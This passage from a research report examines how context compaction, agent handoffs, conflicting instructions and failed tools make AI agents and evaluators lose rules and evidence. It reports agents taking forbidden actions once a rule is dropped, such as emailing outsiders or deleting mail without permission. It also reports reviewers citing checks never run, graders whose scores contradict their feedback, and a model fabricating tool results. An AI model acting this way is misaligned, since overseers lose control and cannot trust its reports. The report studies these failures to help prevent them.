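Salle and colleagues also varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and about twice at the highest. The scores of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which both have windows of about a million tokens, barely changed on PaperBench or on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild an existing program from scratch. Results on a third benchmark were too noisy to show whether the threshold had an effect. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored about 0.60 on PaperBench at thresholds of 260,000 and above, but 0.38 at 160,000.

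The study covered three papers and two programs, with two runs per task at each setting, so it could have missed a modest loss. The scores also exclude runs that produced no valid submission. Even so, a recent model can finish a long task after many compactions.

The researchers think the benchmarks make it easy to recover from compaction because the goal never changes, no user steps in, and the agent's work stays on disk, so the agent can reread its files and continue. A reviewer can reread the code too, but the code doesn't show that the reviewer approved change 60 under the old retry rule, or that it never checked the refund process.

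### Rules disappear more often than goals

ProgramBench forbids agents from copying the original program, using the internet, or submitting work derived from the original. These three rules appear once, in the first message. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of them, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the model was prompted to include constraints. The model writes each summary from the previous one, so a rule that has been dropped rarely reappears.

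Part of this rise probably comes from the mix of models. Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Opus also compacted less often at the lower thresholds, so the averages for later summaries come mostly from the GPT models.

In 44 real coding sessions between people and agents, Salle and colleagues found that compaction dropped rules more often than descriptions of what to build. Of the 269 instructions that still applied when compaction began, the next summary kept 81%. It dropped 6% of the descriptions of features to build, but 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of the limits on what to change. With a second judge model, the measured overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, but rules were still lost more often than feature descriptions. The researchers suggest that a model summarizes what it needs to continue, and that it can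 continue without the rules, though not correctly.

An evaluator's rubric is mostly instructions on how to work. A rule such as "Never pass a change on an empty test report" doesn't describe a feature, so reading the code would not remind the reviewer of it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found heavier losses, mostly with smaller models. They placed standing instructions at the start of contexts of about 100,000 tokens, and the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. Some of these contexts joined more than a hundred separate chats, so a summary could reasonably omit an instruction from the first chat as expired. But even in single coding tasks, no method kept more than 28.6% of the instructions that were already present.

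A rule missing from a summary does no harm if it never comes up or the agent follows it anyway. On ProgramBench, agents broke a rule after 0.6% of the summaries that had dropped it and 0.3% of those that had kept it. In the real sessions, among instructions that came up again, agents violated 29% of the dropped ones and 19% of the kept ones. Both differences could easily be due to chance, and Salle and colleagues don't claim that dropping a rule causes violations.

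### What agents do once the rule is gone

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested this more directly by compacting the context and then making a request that the rule forbids. In one scenario, company policy bars the agent from emailing anyone outside the company. After the agent has done other work and its context has been compacted, a user asks it to send a contract to an outside lawyer.

The experiment used seven models and nine rules. With the full history in context, no agent broke a rule. After one compaction, agents broke the rule in 30% of cases, compared with 47% when they had never been given the rule. Compaction raised the rate from 0% to 50% for the five company-specific rules, but by only 6 percentage points for the four rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. The retry ban is company-specific, and many billing systems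 retry failed payments, so a reviewer that lost the ban would have little reason to object.

Agents broke the rule in 38% of cases when the summary omitted it and 0% when the summary kept it. Those figures include episodes in which planted text interfered with the summary. Results were similar when three other judge models re-scored 81 compaction episodes, with violations in 40% of the 63 episodes where the rule was lost and 0% of the 18 where it survived.

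Chen used two controls to test whether the violations came from deleting the rule or from the length of the context. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it had an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens that included the rule. It broke the rule 60% of the time with a summary that left the rule out, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. This is good evidence that deletion alone can cause violations, but 5,900 tokens is too short to show the effect of a very long context.

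In the other control, one model wrote the summary and another acted on it. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the agent broke the rule, with 15 trials per cell.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek agent | GLM agent | Claude agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

Both the summarizer and the agent that uses its summaries affect how often the rule is broken, although Chen attributes the failure to the summarizer and not the agent. GLM's summaries led to few violations whichever model used them. But with DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule in 93% of trials and Claude in 33%. A team that compacts its reviewer's context should therefore test both the model that writes the summaries and the one that gives the verdicts.

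The summaries were deliberately short. When Chen cut the word limit from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%. A team that allows longer summaries should expect fewer violations than the headline 30%, although the longer summaries in Salle and colleagues' study also dropped rules.

The two studies can both be right. An agent rebuilding a program may go a long time without a reason to use the internet, while Chen's agents always got a request that the rule forbade. A reviewer is closer to Chen's agents in this respect, because it needs the ban to judge each change that retries a payment.

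### Putting the rules back word for word

Chen's remedy, *constraint pinning*, keeps the rules outside the summary and inserts them word for word after each compaction. This brought violations to 0% in all seven models and added about 47 tokens. It still worked when the relevant rule was one of 16 pinned rules. It also did not make agents too cautious, as they completed 99% of the permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history.

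Wang and colleagues used a small model to collect the rules. It read each user message separately and added any standing instruction to a list, which kept 90% to 95% of the instructions. On questions with two possible answers, adding the list to the summary raised compliance from about 54%, close to guessing, to between 93% and 96%.

Reinserting a rule doesn't always make up for other errors in the summary. In another of their experiments, a user told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act without permission. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails in 30 of the 100 afterward. When the user's next message restated the instruction, it still deleted emails in 13. In one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, which may explain why restating the instruction didn't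 always work.

Pinning also preserves outdated rules. If the billing team pins its rules at change 1 and never updates them, the software will restore the limit of three retries after every compaction. Someone has to update the list whenever a rule changes, and a person should approve each update.

### The right answer without the evidence

A summary can also remove the evidence for a verdict without changing the verdict. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a model shorten 300 short texts to at most 25% of their tokens by keeping the sentences it thought the current question needed. The model then answered that question correctly 11.4 points more often than after random deletion of the same amount, but it did no better than random deletion on later questions.

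Summaries written for the current question showed the same weakness. General-purpose summaries did 8 to 11 points better on later questions than random deletion. The billing team should therefore ask for a summary for the rest of the project, not just change 180. But in records of agents serving shop customers, choosing what to keep based on the next action also helped with later actions, by 22 points over random deletion.

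One of their tests resembles an evaluator's job, because the model reads a document and decides whether it supports a claim. When the document was cut down to text selected for one claim, the model gave the right verdict on other claims 25.2 points more often than after random deletion. But if the evidence for a claim has been removed, the remaining text supports only the verdict "not enough info". The model did no better than with random deletion when its verdicts were scored against the remaining text. It presumably got some verdicts right from general knowledge or from hints in that text.

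Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, describe *silent evidence loss*, in which compression removes evidence and the model answers anyway. In their example, compression removes a travel guide's sentence telling readers to drive on the right. One model still answers "the right" because that is its default, while another now answers "the left". For each pair of tests on their development data, they deleted a key sentence in one test and another sentence of the same length in the other. In 63% to 78% of pairs, neither deletion changed the model's answer. Some of those answers may still have had support elsewhere in the text, so these figures don't give the share of unsupported answers.

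A team can't confirm that evidence survived compaction by checking that its reviewer gives the same verdict before and after. Suppose change 195 depends on change 90, and the summary contains only "change 90: tests passed". The reviewer may approve change 195 and cite those tests, although it no longer has the test report and can't tell whether all the tests ran or whether they covered refunds. A person reading that citation would reasonably assume that the reviewer had checked the report. A reviewer with tools could rerun the tests, but it can't recover a deleted message or a test result from a system that has since changed.

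Summaries can also obscure whether someone stated a detail or the summarizer assumed it. Miao, Zhu and Jiang (2026), in *Provenance Loss and Repair in Multilingual Compaction*, had models turn English customer messages into notes in other languages. The Spanish for "exhausted" is *agotado* for a man and *agotada* for a woman, so a note with *agotada* may reflect a gender the customer stated or one the model guessed. Models recovered 90% of the stated details of this kind when they had the original messages and 34% when they had only the notes.

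The paper's remedy is to write *agotado/a* when the message leaves the gender open, and to tell the next reader what this means. This made all five models more accurate. The details are specific to grammar, but a review summary could similarly distinguish "the tests ran and passed" from "the report listed no failures".

### Checking the summary

The best time to check a summary is before the software deletes the original. Lei and Liu's detector, SELD, compares how a model responds to the original and compressed contexts. Before it answers, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score for coming next. If $z_O$ is the list of scores with the original context and $z_X$ the list with the compressed one, then

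$$\text{SELD}(X) = 1 - \rho(z_X, z_O)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the lists. The result is zero if the pattern of scores stays the same, and it can rise even if the top answer doesn't change. Among pairs of equally long deletions that left the answer unchanged, SELD identified the one that removed evidence 83% of the time. The best competing method managed 70%, and guessing would give 50%. But choosing the worse of two deletions is easier than deciding whether a single summary is safe. The method also needs the model's complete scores, which commercial services usually don't provide. (Whether a model can itself report such a loss is a question for a later section.)

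Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, split summaries into entries and had a decision model estimate whether each came from a tool output or the previous summary. About 18% of all entries had no such source, but the share was 68% for open tasks and 86% for requests listed as pending. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent had carried out a specific entry in the summary. No tool output supported 22 of these entries, and tool outputs contradicted another three.

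In one case, a user asked an agent for a copy of a habit log with a correction, "I did not meditate today". The summary recorded this as a decision to leave meditation out, so the agent deleted the line instead of changing the answer to "no". Removing summary entries that had no source raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 points, depending on the model and benchmark.

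The filter checks where an entry came from, not whether it is true. Of the entries with a source, 92.2% were correct, compared with 90.6% of those without one, so most of the entries it removes are correct. Because the previous summary counts as a source, an error that gets through once can pass again at every later compaction. Earlier user messages don't count as sources, so the filter could remove the retry ban from the billing reviewer's summary. Min and Chen note that the filter would need to treat those messages as sources in longer conversations.

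A summary line can also have a source but omit an essential condition. *KEEP-Bench* (2026), a test of compressed contexts, counts a conditional statement as preserved only if its condition also survives. The billing summary's line approving the payment module would fail that standard.

Checking the lines in a summary can't reveal what it leaves out, and *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 90% of compaction failures to omissions. In its system, the agent continues with the full context while another process writes the summary. A judge then checks whether the summary contains the facts and plans behind the steps the agent took in the meantime, and the system repairs the summary if it doesn't. This raised success on a set of software bugs by 2.6 to 8.8 points. But the agent took only two to four steps on average while the summary was being written. For the billing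 reviewer, those steps might all concern a single change, so the check would miss a lost refund rule that first matters at change 230.

### The missing test on evaluators

None of these studies compacted an evaluator's own rubric and evidence. Most tested agents doing tasks, and the rest tested models that answered questions or checked claims using shortened text. The system in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) uses fixed rules to shorten an agent's trajectory before a judge reads it. This can remove evidence, but the judge starts with a new context and the full rubric.

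*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* provides indirect evidence that the loss would matter, since using a more capable judge didn't make up for missing material. But the judges needed only a small part of the available material, so a well-chosen summary might be enough.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows how easily a test could miss the damage. A judge saw only a customer's request and an agent's final reply, and it flagged 34% to 76% of runs with faults that didn't affect the reply. But for these faults, it saw exactly the same text as for the sound run that each came from, so it flagged the sound runs just as often. When the same model received instructions to check each step, it caught every such fault and wrongly flagged none of the 100 sound runs. Mohammadi therefore recommends measuring

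$$D = P(\text{fail} \mid \text{faulty}) - P(\text{fail} \mid \text{sound})$$

on matched pairs. A reviewer that rejects 60% of everything catches 60% of the faults, but its $D$ is zero.

The missing test could start from a long review session in which the rubric appears once, as an ordinary message. The experimenters would compact copies of the session one, five and ten times, and keep one uncompacted copy as a baseline. Each copy would then judge the same pairs of new changes, identical except that one change in each pair has a planted fault. Some faults would break a rule from early in the session, some would be clear only from an old test result, and some would be visible in the change itself.

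At each stage, some copies would get only the default summary, others the summary plus the rubric word for word, and others both plus access to the full history on disk. The experimenters would compare $D$ across the copies. They would also check every rule and test result that a reviewer cited, and count the correct verdicts that rested on something the reviewer could no longer see and hadn't reopened. If restoring the rubric brought $D$ back to the baseline, a team could fix most of the problem by adding a few hundred tokens. If reviewers still missed the faults that depend on old test results, the team would also need to store the evidence and make the reviewer open it before citing it.

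## What is lost when one agent hands work to another?

After compaction, the same model continues the same job. In a handoff, the receiving agent did none of the earlier work, may have a different role, and often can't open the original record. When the second reviewer joins the billing project at change 240, most of its information about the first 239 changes comes from its predecessor's note. Anthropic describes a tradeoff for long-running agents between compaction, which preserves continuity, and a new session, which offers a clean slate but depends on a handoff file with enough information for the next agent to continue.

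After a handoff, the receiving agent also becomes responsible for acting on what the note contains. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that an uncertain decision often reaches the next agent with no sign of the uncertainty, and that agent then trusts it too much. For example, a reviewer that is 55% sure and one that is 99% sure may both write "approved".

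### Summaries of summaries

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much of what an agent learns reaches its successors, using 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one world, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The agent has to discover that two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials and that the buttons start and complete a timed operation. Each attempt, or "life", scores from 0 to 5. Agents with no information usually failed, while agents given a 300-character statement of the rules almost always did well, so a note of that length can hold everything an agent needs.

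In one condition, a single agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents played one life each, and each passed only a 300-character note to the next. All six models learned less in the chain, which lost 19% to 48% of the single agent's gain from its history. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent did in its fourth life.

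To find the cause, Liu added two more chains. In one, each new agent received the complete record of earlier lives. In the other, each agent received a 300-character note, but the writer of that note could read the complete record. Let $M$ be the single agent's average score over the last four lives, $F$ the score with the full record, $C$ the score with notes written from the record, and $R$ the score with notes written from earlier notes. The loss then splits into three parts:

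$$M - R = (M - F) + (F - C) + (C - R)$$

The table shows how many points each model lost from changing the agent, from summarizing once and from summarizing repeatedly, in the ten worlds where that model lost the most. A negative number means the new agents did better.

| Model | Total loss | Changing the agent | Summarizing once | Summarizing repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.31 | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
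| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.59 | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.03 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Writing each note from the original record recovered 82% of the loss for Astra and 70% for Sol, but only 40% for the weaker Terra. These figures are probably somewhat high, because Liu chose the worlds for their large losses, and some of those losses may have been bad luck. Across all 56 worlds, the same change recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points that Sol lost, or 61%.

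Liu asked the writers to revise the inherited note, to mark which rules they had verified, or to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open. None of these instructions helped much or made up for not having the record. Raising the character limit from 300 to 1,500 did help, increasing Sol's score from 1.65 to 3.83, perhaps because the writers could include raw observations as well as conclusions.

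The loss was almost zero in worlds that Sol could solve within two lives, and largest in those that took it longer. When a rule takes several lives to work out, the first writers have only scattered observations and don't know which of them matter. A similar problem arises in the billing project, where two harmless-looking changes together charge a customer twice. If the first reviewer sees only one change and the second sees only the other, neither has a conclusion to write down. Mistakes also tend to persist. When one of Sol's notes misstated a rule, the next note repeated the error 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time.

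Liu recommends storing the raw record and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. But these agents played short games, and the records of several lives fit in one context. The billing project's record became too long for the first reviewer's context window at change 180, so the summary writer would have to search it or read it in parts, which Liu didn't test.

### How a stop becomes a caveat

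The handoff note may also weaken something the first agent understood correctly. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) began with 1,296 cases in which a reviewing model had correctly found a reason to stop, such as a missing security approval. A second model wrote the handoff, and a third chose an action without seeing the full policy. In one case, the second model called the approval "a formality that will be completed after". The third model acknowledged that the approval was missing but asked to send the document anyway.

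The researchers created conditions that encouraged different rewordings. The table shows how often each weakened the stop, according to both the study's main measure and a separate model auditor. It also shows how often the next agent then chose the forbidden action.

| What the handoff did | Weakened, main measure (%) | Weakened, model auditor (%) | Forbidden action (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7 | 65.0 | 60.8 |
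| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4 | 47.2 | 33.3 |
| Summarized the case over several steps | 97.2 | 86.1 | 31.9 |
| Treated the stop as a change to an existing plan | 65.3 | 34.7 | 29.2 |
| Cited a similar case or an exception | 38.3 | 27.5 | 24.2 |

When the handoff directly stated the instruction to stop, the next agent never chose the forbidden action. The most dangerous rewording left the approval to the next agent, although repeated summarizing weakened the instruction more often.

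The measured loss depends on who judges it. The main measure combined text matching with labels from the model that had written the handoff. In a condition called "restart state", that measure classed the stop as weakened in 50% of cases and the auditor in none. The next agent chose the forbidden action in only 1.4% of those cases, so the auditor's result probably reflected the practical effect better there. Five other models judged 240 handoffs without knowing how the researchers had produced them. Their majority agreed with the main measure 93% of the time on whether the stop still held, but only 65% on whether the handoff preserved who could lift it. The forbidden-action rates don't depend on any of these judgments, because Sun and colleagues compared each action with permissions they had fixed in advance.

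Those rates depend on the next agent's instructions, which were to trust the handoff and treat caveats as non-binding. In a test that reused 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, telling the agent to check for authorization cut the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. The instruction did not repair the handoffs, so an agent without it would still be at risk. Rates also varied widely between models. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never chose the forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning chose it 58.3% of the time.

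Repairing the handoffs also reduced forbidden actions, from 85.2% to zero. The researchers added to each handoff the stop itself, the condition for lifting it, who could resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. In a related test, adding only an explicit stop also reduced forbidden actions to zero, while adding only the missing condition left them at 73.4%. A reviewer who notes that a test is missing must therefore also state that the next reviewer can't pass the change without that test.

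### Facts that arrive without their rules

Rules can disappear from a handoff even when every fact survives, much as they do when an agent compacts its own context. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied handoffs in 36 invented workplace scenarios. An agent had to pass on facts, such as a meeting time, and limits, such as "for the coordinator only". A model judge scored each item 1 if it survived intact, 0.75 if paraphrased, 0.35 if weakened and 0 if absent, and agreed with human labels on 92% of a 100-item sample.

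When handoffs were limited to 25 words, facts scored an average of 0.97 to 1.00 across three models, but the rules on their use averaged 0.56 to 0.69, and 25% to 39% of those rules were lost completely. A reviewer's note would normally be much longer, and at baseline, without hard word limits, the rules averaged 0.88 to 0.95. However, on 493 records from another research group, compression reduced the average for rules to 0.28.

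The wording of a rule also affected how often the next agent obeyed it. When the handoff note contained a private fact and no instruction about it, GPT-5-mini disclosed the fact in 44 of 48 cases. Adding "use discretion" reduced this to 35, "please consider not disclosing" to 6, and an explicit statement that the fact was confidential to 2. By analogy, "be careful with refunds" would probably do little to stop the second billing reviewer from approving a refund change.

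A structured form helps only if its entries are correct. A field that listed who could see each fact reduced disclosures to zero, but when Wang and colleagues reversed the entries in that field, GPT-5-mini disclosed the fact in 44 of 48 cases.

### How a doubt becomes a fact

Models also tend to make claims sound more certain when they rewrite them. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to paraphrase or simplify sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. In one case, a model turned a possible explanation for a feature on a chest X-ray into a definite one. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the expressed certainty as to lower it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased medical sentences, it had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one round and 40% after five.

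Adding instructions to preserve both meaning and certainty made rewrites about as likely to increase certainty as to decrease it, but roughly 40% of the scientific rewrites still changed it. The figures are uncertain because a model judged the changes, and people who judged a sample agreed only weakly with each other.

An invented example shows how this could happen between reviewers. At change 228, the first billing reviewer writes: "A refund on a pending payment may pay the customer twice. No test covers this. Don't pass any refund changes until one does." At change 240, it writes in its handoff note: "Refunds: possible double payout on pending payments, to confirm in later testing. All tests pass." After the second reviewer's first compaction, its summary reads: "Refunds checked by previous reviewer. Tests pass."

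The handoff note reduced the stop to a caveat and assigned the missing test to no one. "All tests pass" made the module look safe, but no test covered the problem, and the reviewer had been reading empty reports since change 210. The later summary left out the caveat. If the second reviewer approves a refund change at change 270, it can cite an earlier check that nobody carried out. None of the studies cited here measured how often this happens between evaluators, but the experiments on other agents make each step plausible.

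### What a handoff note should carry

A good note would have recorded the first reviewer's decision to stop, the reason for it and the gaps in the reviewer's checks. The table shows what such a note could contain.

| Contents | Entry in the billing project |
|---|---|
| Criteria, word for word, with dates | "No automatic retries of failed payments. In force since change 120." |
| Open questions and what they block | "A refund on a pending payment may pay twice. Pass no refund changes until a test covers this. Only the team lead can lift this stop." |
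| Checks run and not run | "Last complete test run: change 209. Tests run at change 210: 0. Refunds on pending payments: never tested." |
| Sources and dates | "Refund problem first recorded at change 228. Full review and test logs are in the project archive." |

Software can fill in some of these entries more reliably than the reviewer can. *Handoff Debt* tested notes in which a program recorded the files changed, the last test command and its result, while a model described what remained uncertain and what to do next. At change 210, the reviewer wrote that it had found no failures, but a program that counted tests would have recorded zero. In the paper, software also gave the new agent the original task word for word. An evaluator should likewise get its criteria from the team's current rules rather than its predecessor's restatement of them.

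In that study, coding agents given notes needed 20% to 46% fewer steps than agents given only the code, and agents given the full record needed 57% to 59% fewer. Structured notes did not consistently beat ordinary summaries, because a fixed form could leave out an important clue. Some notes omitted the exact test command, and some agents trusted a predecessor's mistaken interpretation. The second billing reviewer should therefore have access to the full record and use the note as a guide to it.

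The handoff note should leave out old scores for work that may come back revised, because Kapetanovic and colleagues found that such scores influence the next judge.

Each open question also needs a named owner. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude agents in teams tested the whole system less often than a single agent did, and more often ignored, explained away or passed on the problems they found. Appointing a safety lead and giving the team a written safety specification most reliably brought its behavior back to that of a single agent.

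If the first session is still available, the new reviewer can ask it about anything unclear. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) classified handoff errors in 824 logs from teams of agents. They attributed 29% to missing details, 27% to unclear or shifting references, 37% to faulty information passed on as correct, and the rest to giving an agent work it wasn't suited for. Their system, AgentAsk, asks a short question when a handoff looks faulty, and raised accuracy by up to 4.69%. A question could recover a detail that the first billing reviewer left out of its note. But if the second reviewer asks whether the tests passed, the first may repeat its mistake about the empty report, so the second should open the report itself.

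## How do conflicting instructions and failed tools corrupt a verdict?

If the second billing reviewer opens the latest test report instead of trusting its predecessor's note, it will find the report empty, because the test tool has crashed on start-up since change 210. The empty report provides no evidence about the code. The reviewer also lacks a sound basis for a verdict when one instruction requires it to pass a change, another requires it to fail the same change, and it doesn't know which instruction prevails. In experiments, language models in both situations often gave an answer anyway.

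### Judges that side with the wrong instruction

An assistant's system prompt is supposed to take precedence over later user requests. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges respect this order. Each judge ranked several responses by how well they followed their instructions, and the researchers compared its ranking with human labels. A score of 1 means the ranking fully matched the labels, 0 means it agreed no more than chance, and −1 means it reversed them.

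Fifty of the benchmark's 842 instructions come from a collection in which system and user prompts often conflict. In one, the system prompt requires exactly three bullet points and at least two words in capitals, while the user asks for five bullet points and no capitals. Both instructions still apply, unlike the old retry limit in the billing project, which the ban had replaced. On this subset, 14 of 16 judges scored below zero, which is worse than chance. GLM-4.6, a large open model, scored −0.57, so it ordered only about one pair in five correctly, ignoring ties. Only GPT-5-mini, at 0.21, and Gemini 3 Flash, at 0.16, scored above zero.

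A judge that guessed at random would score near zero. Scores this far below zero suggest that the judges consistently applied a wrong rule, and Wen and colleagues found that judges tended to prefer responses that obeyed the user and broke the system prompt. A billing reviewer with this tendency would credit a change for doing what its developer asked, even if the team's rules forbid it, and would probably make the same mistake if asked again.

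These judges compared responses without a list of requirements. A checklist raised GLM-4.6's score from 0.19 to 0.41 across all the benchmark's instructions with system prompts, including those without conflicts. But whoever writes the checklist has to resolve any conflict first. In the example above, the checklist contains only the system prompt's requirements. The billing team could likewise give its reviewer a checklist drawn from the team's rules that leaves out the developer's wishes.

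Some small judges barely respond to their instructions or the answers they grade. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* tested Qwen2.5-7B as a judge and found that it usually kept its verdict when the grading criterion was reversed. When the criterion stayed the same and the judge graded one answer written to meet it and another written to violate it, it gave the expected opposite verdicts in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. A classifier that saw only the criterion predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance, but that alone doesn't show that the judge ignored the answers, since some criteria are harder to meet than others. The paired answers are stronger evidence, although a model wrote them and some may not have met or violated the criterion as intended. A team can run a similar test on its own reviewer with a few changes that clearly break a rule, each paired with a corrected version.

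### Feedback that contradicts the score

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of sound prose accompanying an unsound verdict. In the study, language models graded a university computer-vision exam taken by 570 students. Two people had already graded each student's work, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. The rubric called for partial credit, but the researchers then added a short preamble like one a strict instructor might write. It told the model to be harsh, to award the lowest defensible score for flawed work, and to "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

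With the preamble, 14 of 17 open models were off by at least 8 points on average. Three of them stopped grading and gave almost every student zero.

Both human graders gave one student full marks, 12 out of 12, on the first question. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote that the student had completed most of the tasks correctly and listed partial credit that added up to 10 points, but it returned a score of 0. The researchers read the feedback from two models by hand and found that, on that question, 20% of one model's zeros and 43% of the other's came with feedback that awarded credit. Most of these contradictions were smaller, with feedback that awarded under three points on average.

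Here the explanation was closer to the truth than the score, which didn't follow from it, whereas a false premise can make both the explanation and the verdict wrong. Software can catch this mismatch by adding up the credit in the feedback and comparing the total with the score. In the billing project, the reviewer could mark each rule as met, broken or unchecked, and a program could work out the verdict from those marks. The verdict would then always match the marks, though the marks themselves could still be wrong.

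Habibullah and colleagues hypothesize that the models followed the preamble when scoring and the rubric when writing feedback. If so, removing the rubric's point-by-point breakdown should ease the conflict and improve the scores. Instead, the average error rose in all five models they tested, by 6.4 points in the worst case. The test wasn't clean, because the rubric table stayed in the prompt and the breakdown may also have helped by reminding models to award credit. But a conflict between score and feedback can't explain why some models marked everyone down.

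The preamble's content mattered much more than its tone. Replacing "strict" with "rigorous" or "fair", while keeping the rules about credit, changed a model's average error by at most about two points. The sentence about partial credit alone made two of three models stop grading.

Commercial models held up better. On this exam, the preamble raised GPT-5.5's average error from 2.4 to 4.4 points and Claude Opus 5's from 3.5 to 5.2. Both became harsher but remained usable. On a second exam, in machine learning, the same preamble made ten open models worse and seven better. The seven had been marking too generously, and the added harshness canceled part of that error. A team that looked only at average error could have mistaken the preamble for an improvement, so it should also check whether the marks tend to be too high or too low.

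The researchers also tried to fix this by prompting alone. When the models graded each line of the rubric in a separate call, three of the four still failed. The researchers then had each model grade once with the harsh preamble and once with a neutral prompt, and used a third call to settle the differences. This restored all four to roughly their accuracy under the neutral prompt but did not improve on it, and it took three calls per question instead of one. Further training on about 3,900 examples graded by people worked better. Afterward, the harsh preambles raised the average error of five small models by at most 0.32 points. A team without such examples can at least retest its evaluator whenever someone edits the instructions, even if the edit seems to change only the tone.

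### Criteria that don't determine a winner

Sometimes every instruction is reasonable, but together they don't settle the case. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to a question about getting to campus. Answer A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while answer B recommends one option in a few words. The rubric has four criteria, and each answer meets a different two. If A's criteria are weighted 35% each and B's 15% each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights makes B win by the same margin.

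Let $x_k$ be 1 if A does better on criterion $k$, −1 if B does better, and 0 if they are level. Let $w_k$ be the weight on that criterion and $\mathcal{W}$ the set of weightings that the rubric allows. The rubric supports a win for A only if

$$\min_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \sum_k w_k x_k > 0$$

which means that A is ahead under every allowed weighting. For B, the largest possible value of the sum must be below zero. If neither condition holds, a judge that names a winner has added a value judgment of its own. Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion" when the judge doesn't declare what it added.

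The TradeoffBench test made the mistake easy to avoid. In the main version, judges saw only a list showing which of two answers was better on each of five criteria, not the answers themselves. Under an explicit rule, they were to name a winner only if one answer was ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none. If each answer was ahead on at least one criterion, they had to reply "underdetermined". They could not weight the criteria or take a majority vote across them.

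Without step-by-step reasoning, six open models correctly handled all 2,855 cases that had no conflict. In the 1,345 cases with a conflict, they still named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, a model chose the same answer again in 577 instances, and that answer was always ahead on more criteria. In those instances, the models were in effect taking a majority vote, which the prompt had prohibited. GLM-4-9B, which had the 81% rate, often chose by position instead. In 766 cases it picked the same position both times, so the winner changed with the order.

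Reasoning almost eliminated these errors. In a similar test, three models with reasoning turned on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't supply a priority that nobody has set. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, read the full text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders. With the explicit rule, it named no winners in 400 judgments. Without the rule, it named a winner in 176, and in 119 of those it didn't state the assumption behind its choice. The required output format also differed between the two versions, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

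An explicit rule also doesn't help if the judge misses the conflict. For 23 pairs of answers to open-ended questions, four human raters agreed on which answer was better on each criterion, and the criteria conflicted. GPT-6.1 Sol had the rule but still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments, and each time its own assessment of the criteria showed no conflict.

There is a good case for letting judges answer "undetermined". Suppose a billing change stops a double charge but slows checkout past the team's limit. If the judge passes it, nobody learns that the team never decided which requirement matters more. An "undetermined" verdict is different from low confidence, because a judge can be certain that the rules don't settle a case.

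The strict rule leaves some cases undecided, and someone has to deal with them. In 30,425 comparisons that people had rated on four criteria, the rule produced a winner in 78% and left the rest open. Pan and colleagues then required every criterion to carry between 20% and 40% of the weight, which settled another 756. Where the raters had an overall preference, these verdicts contradicted it 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for verdicts under the strict rule. That error rate may be acceptable for minor changes, and the team would know which verdicts depended on the added weight limits.

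### When a tool returns an error, or should have

A tool can fail loudly, by returning an error, or silently, by returning empty, damaged or partial data without reporting an error. The main experiments on both kinds of failure tested agents rather than evaluators.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash by asking for facts that only a tool could provide, such as an account balance, and making every tool call fail. A response counted as dishonest if it presented an unusable value as the answer, invented one, or gave a false reason for not answering. No responses were dishonest when the tool returned an error status, but 45.3% were when the status was "ok" and a redaction marker had replaced the value. The rate was 8.1% for empty results and 3.5% for results cut off before the value, where the missing value is easier to notice.

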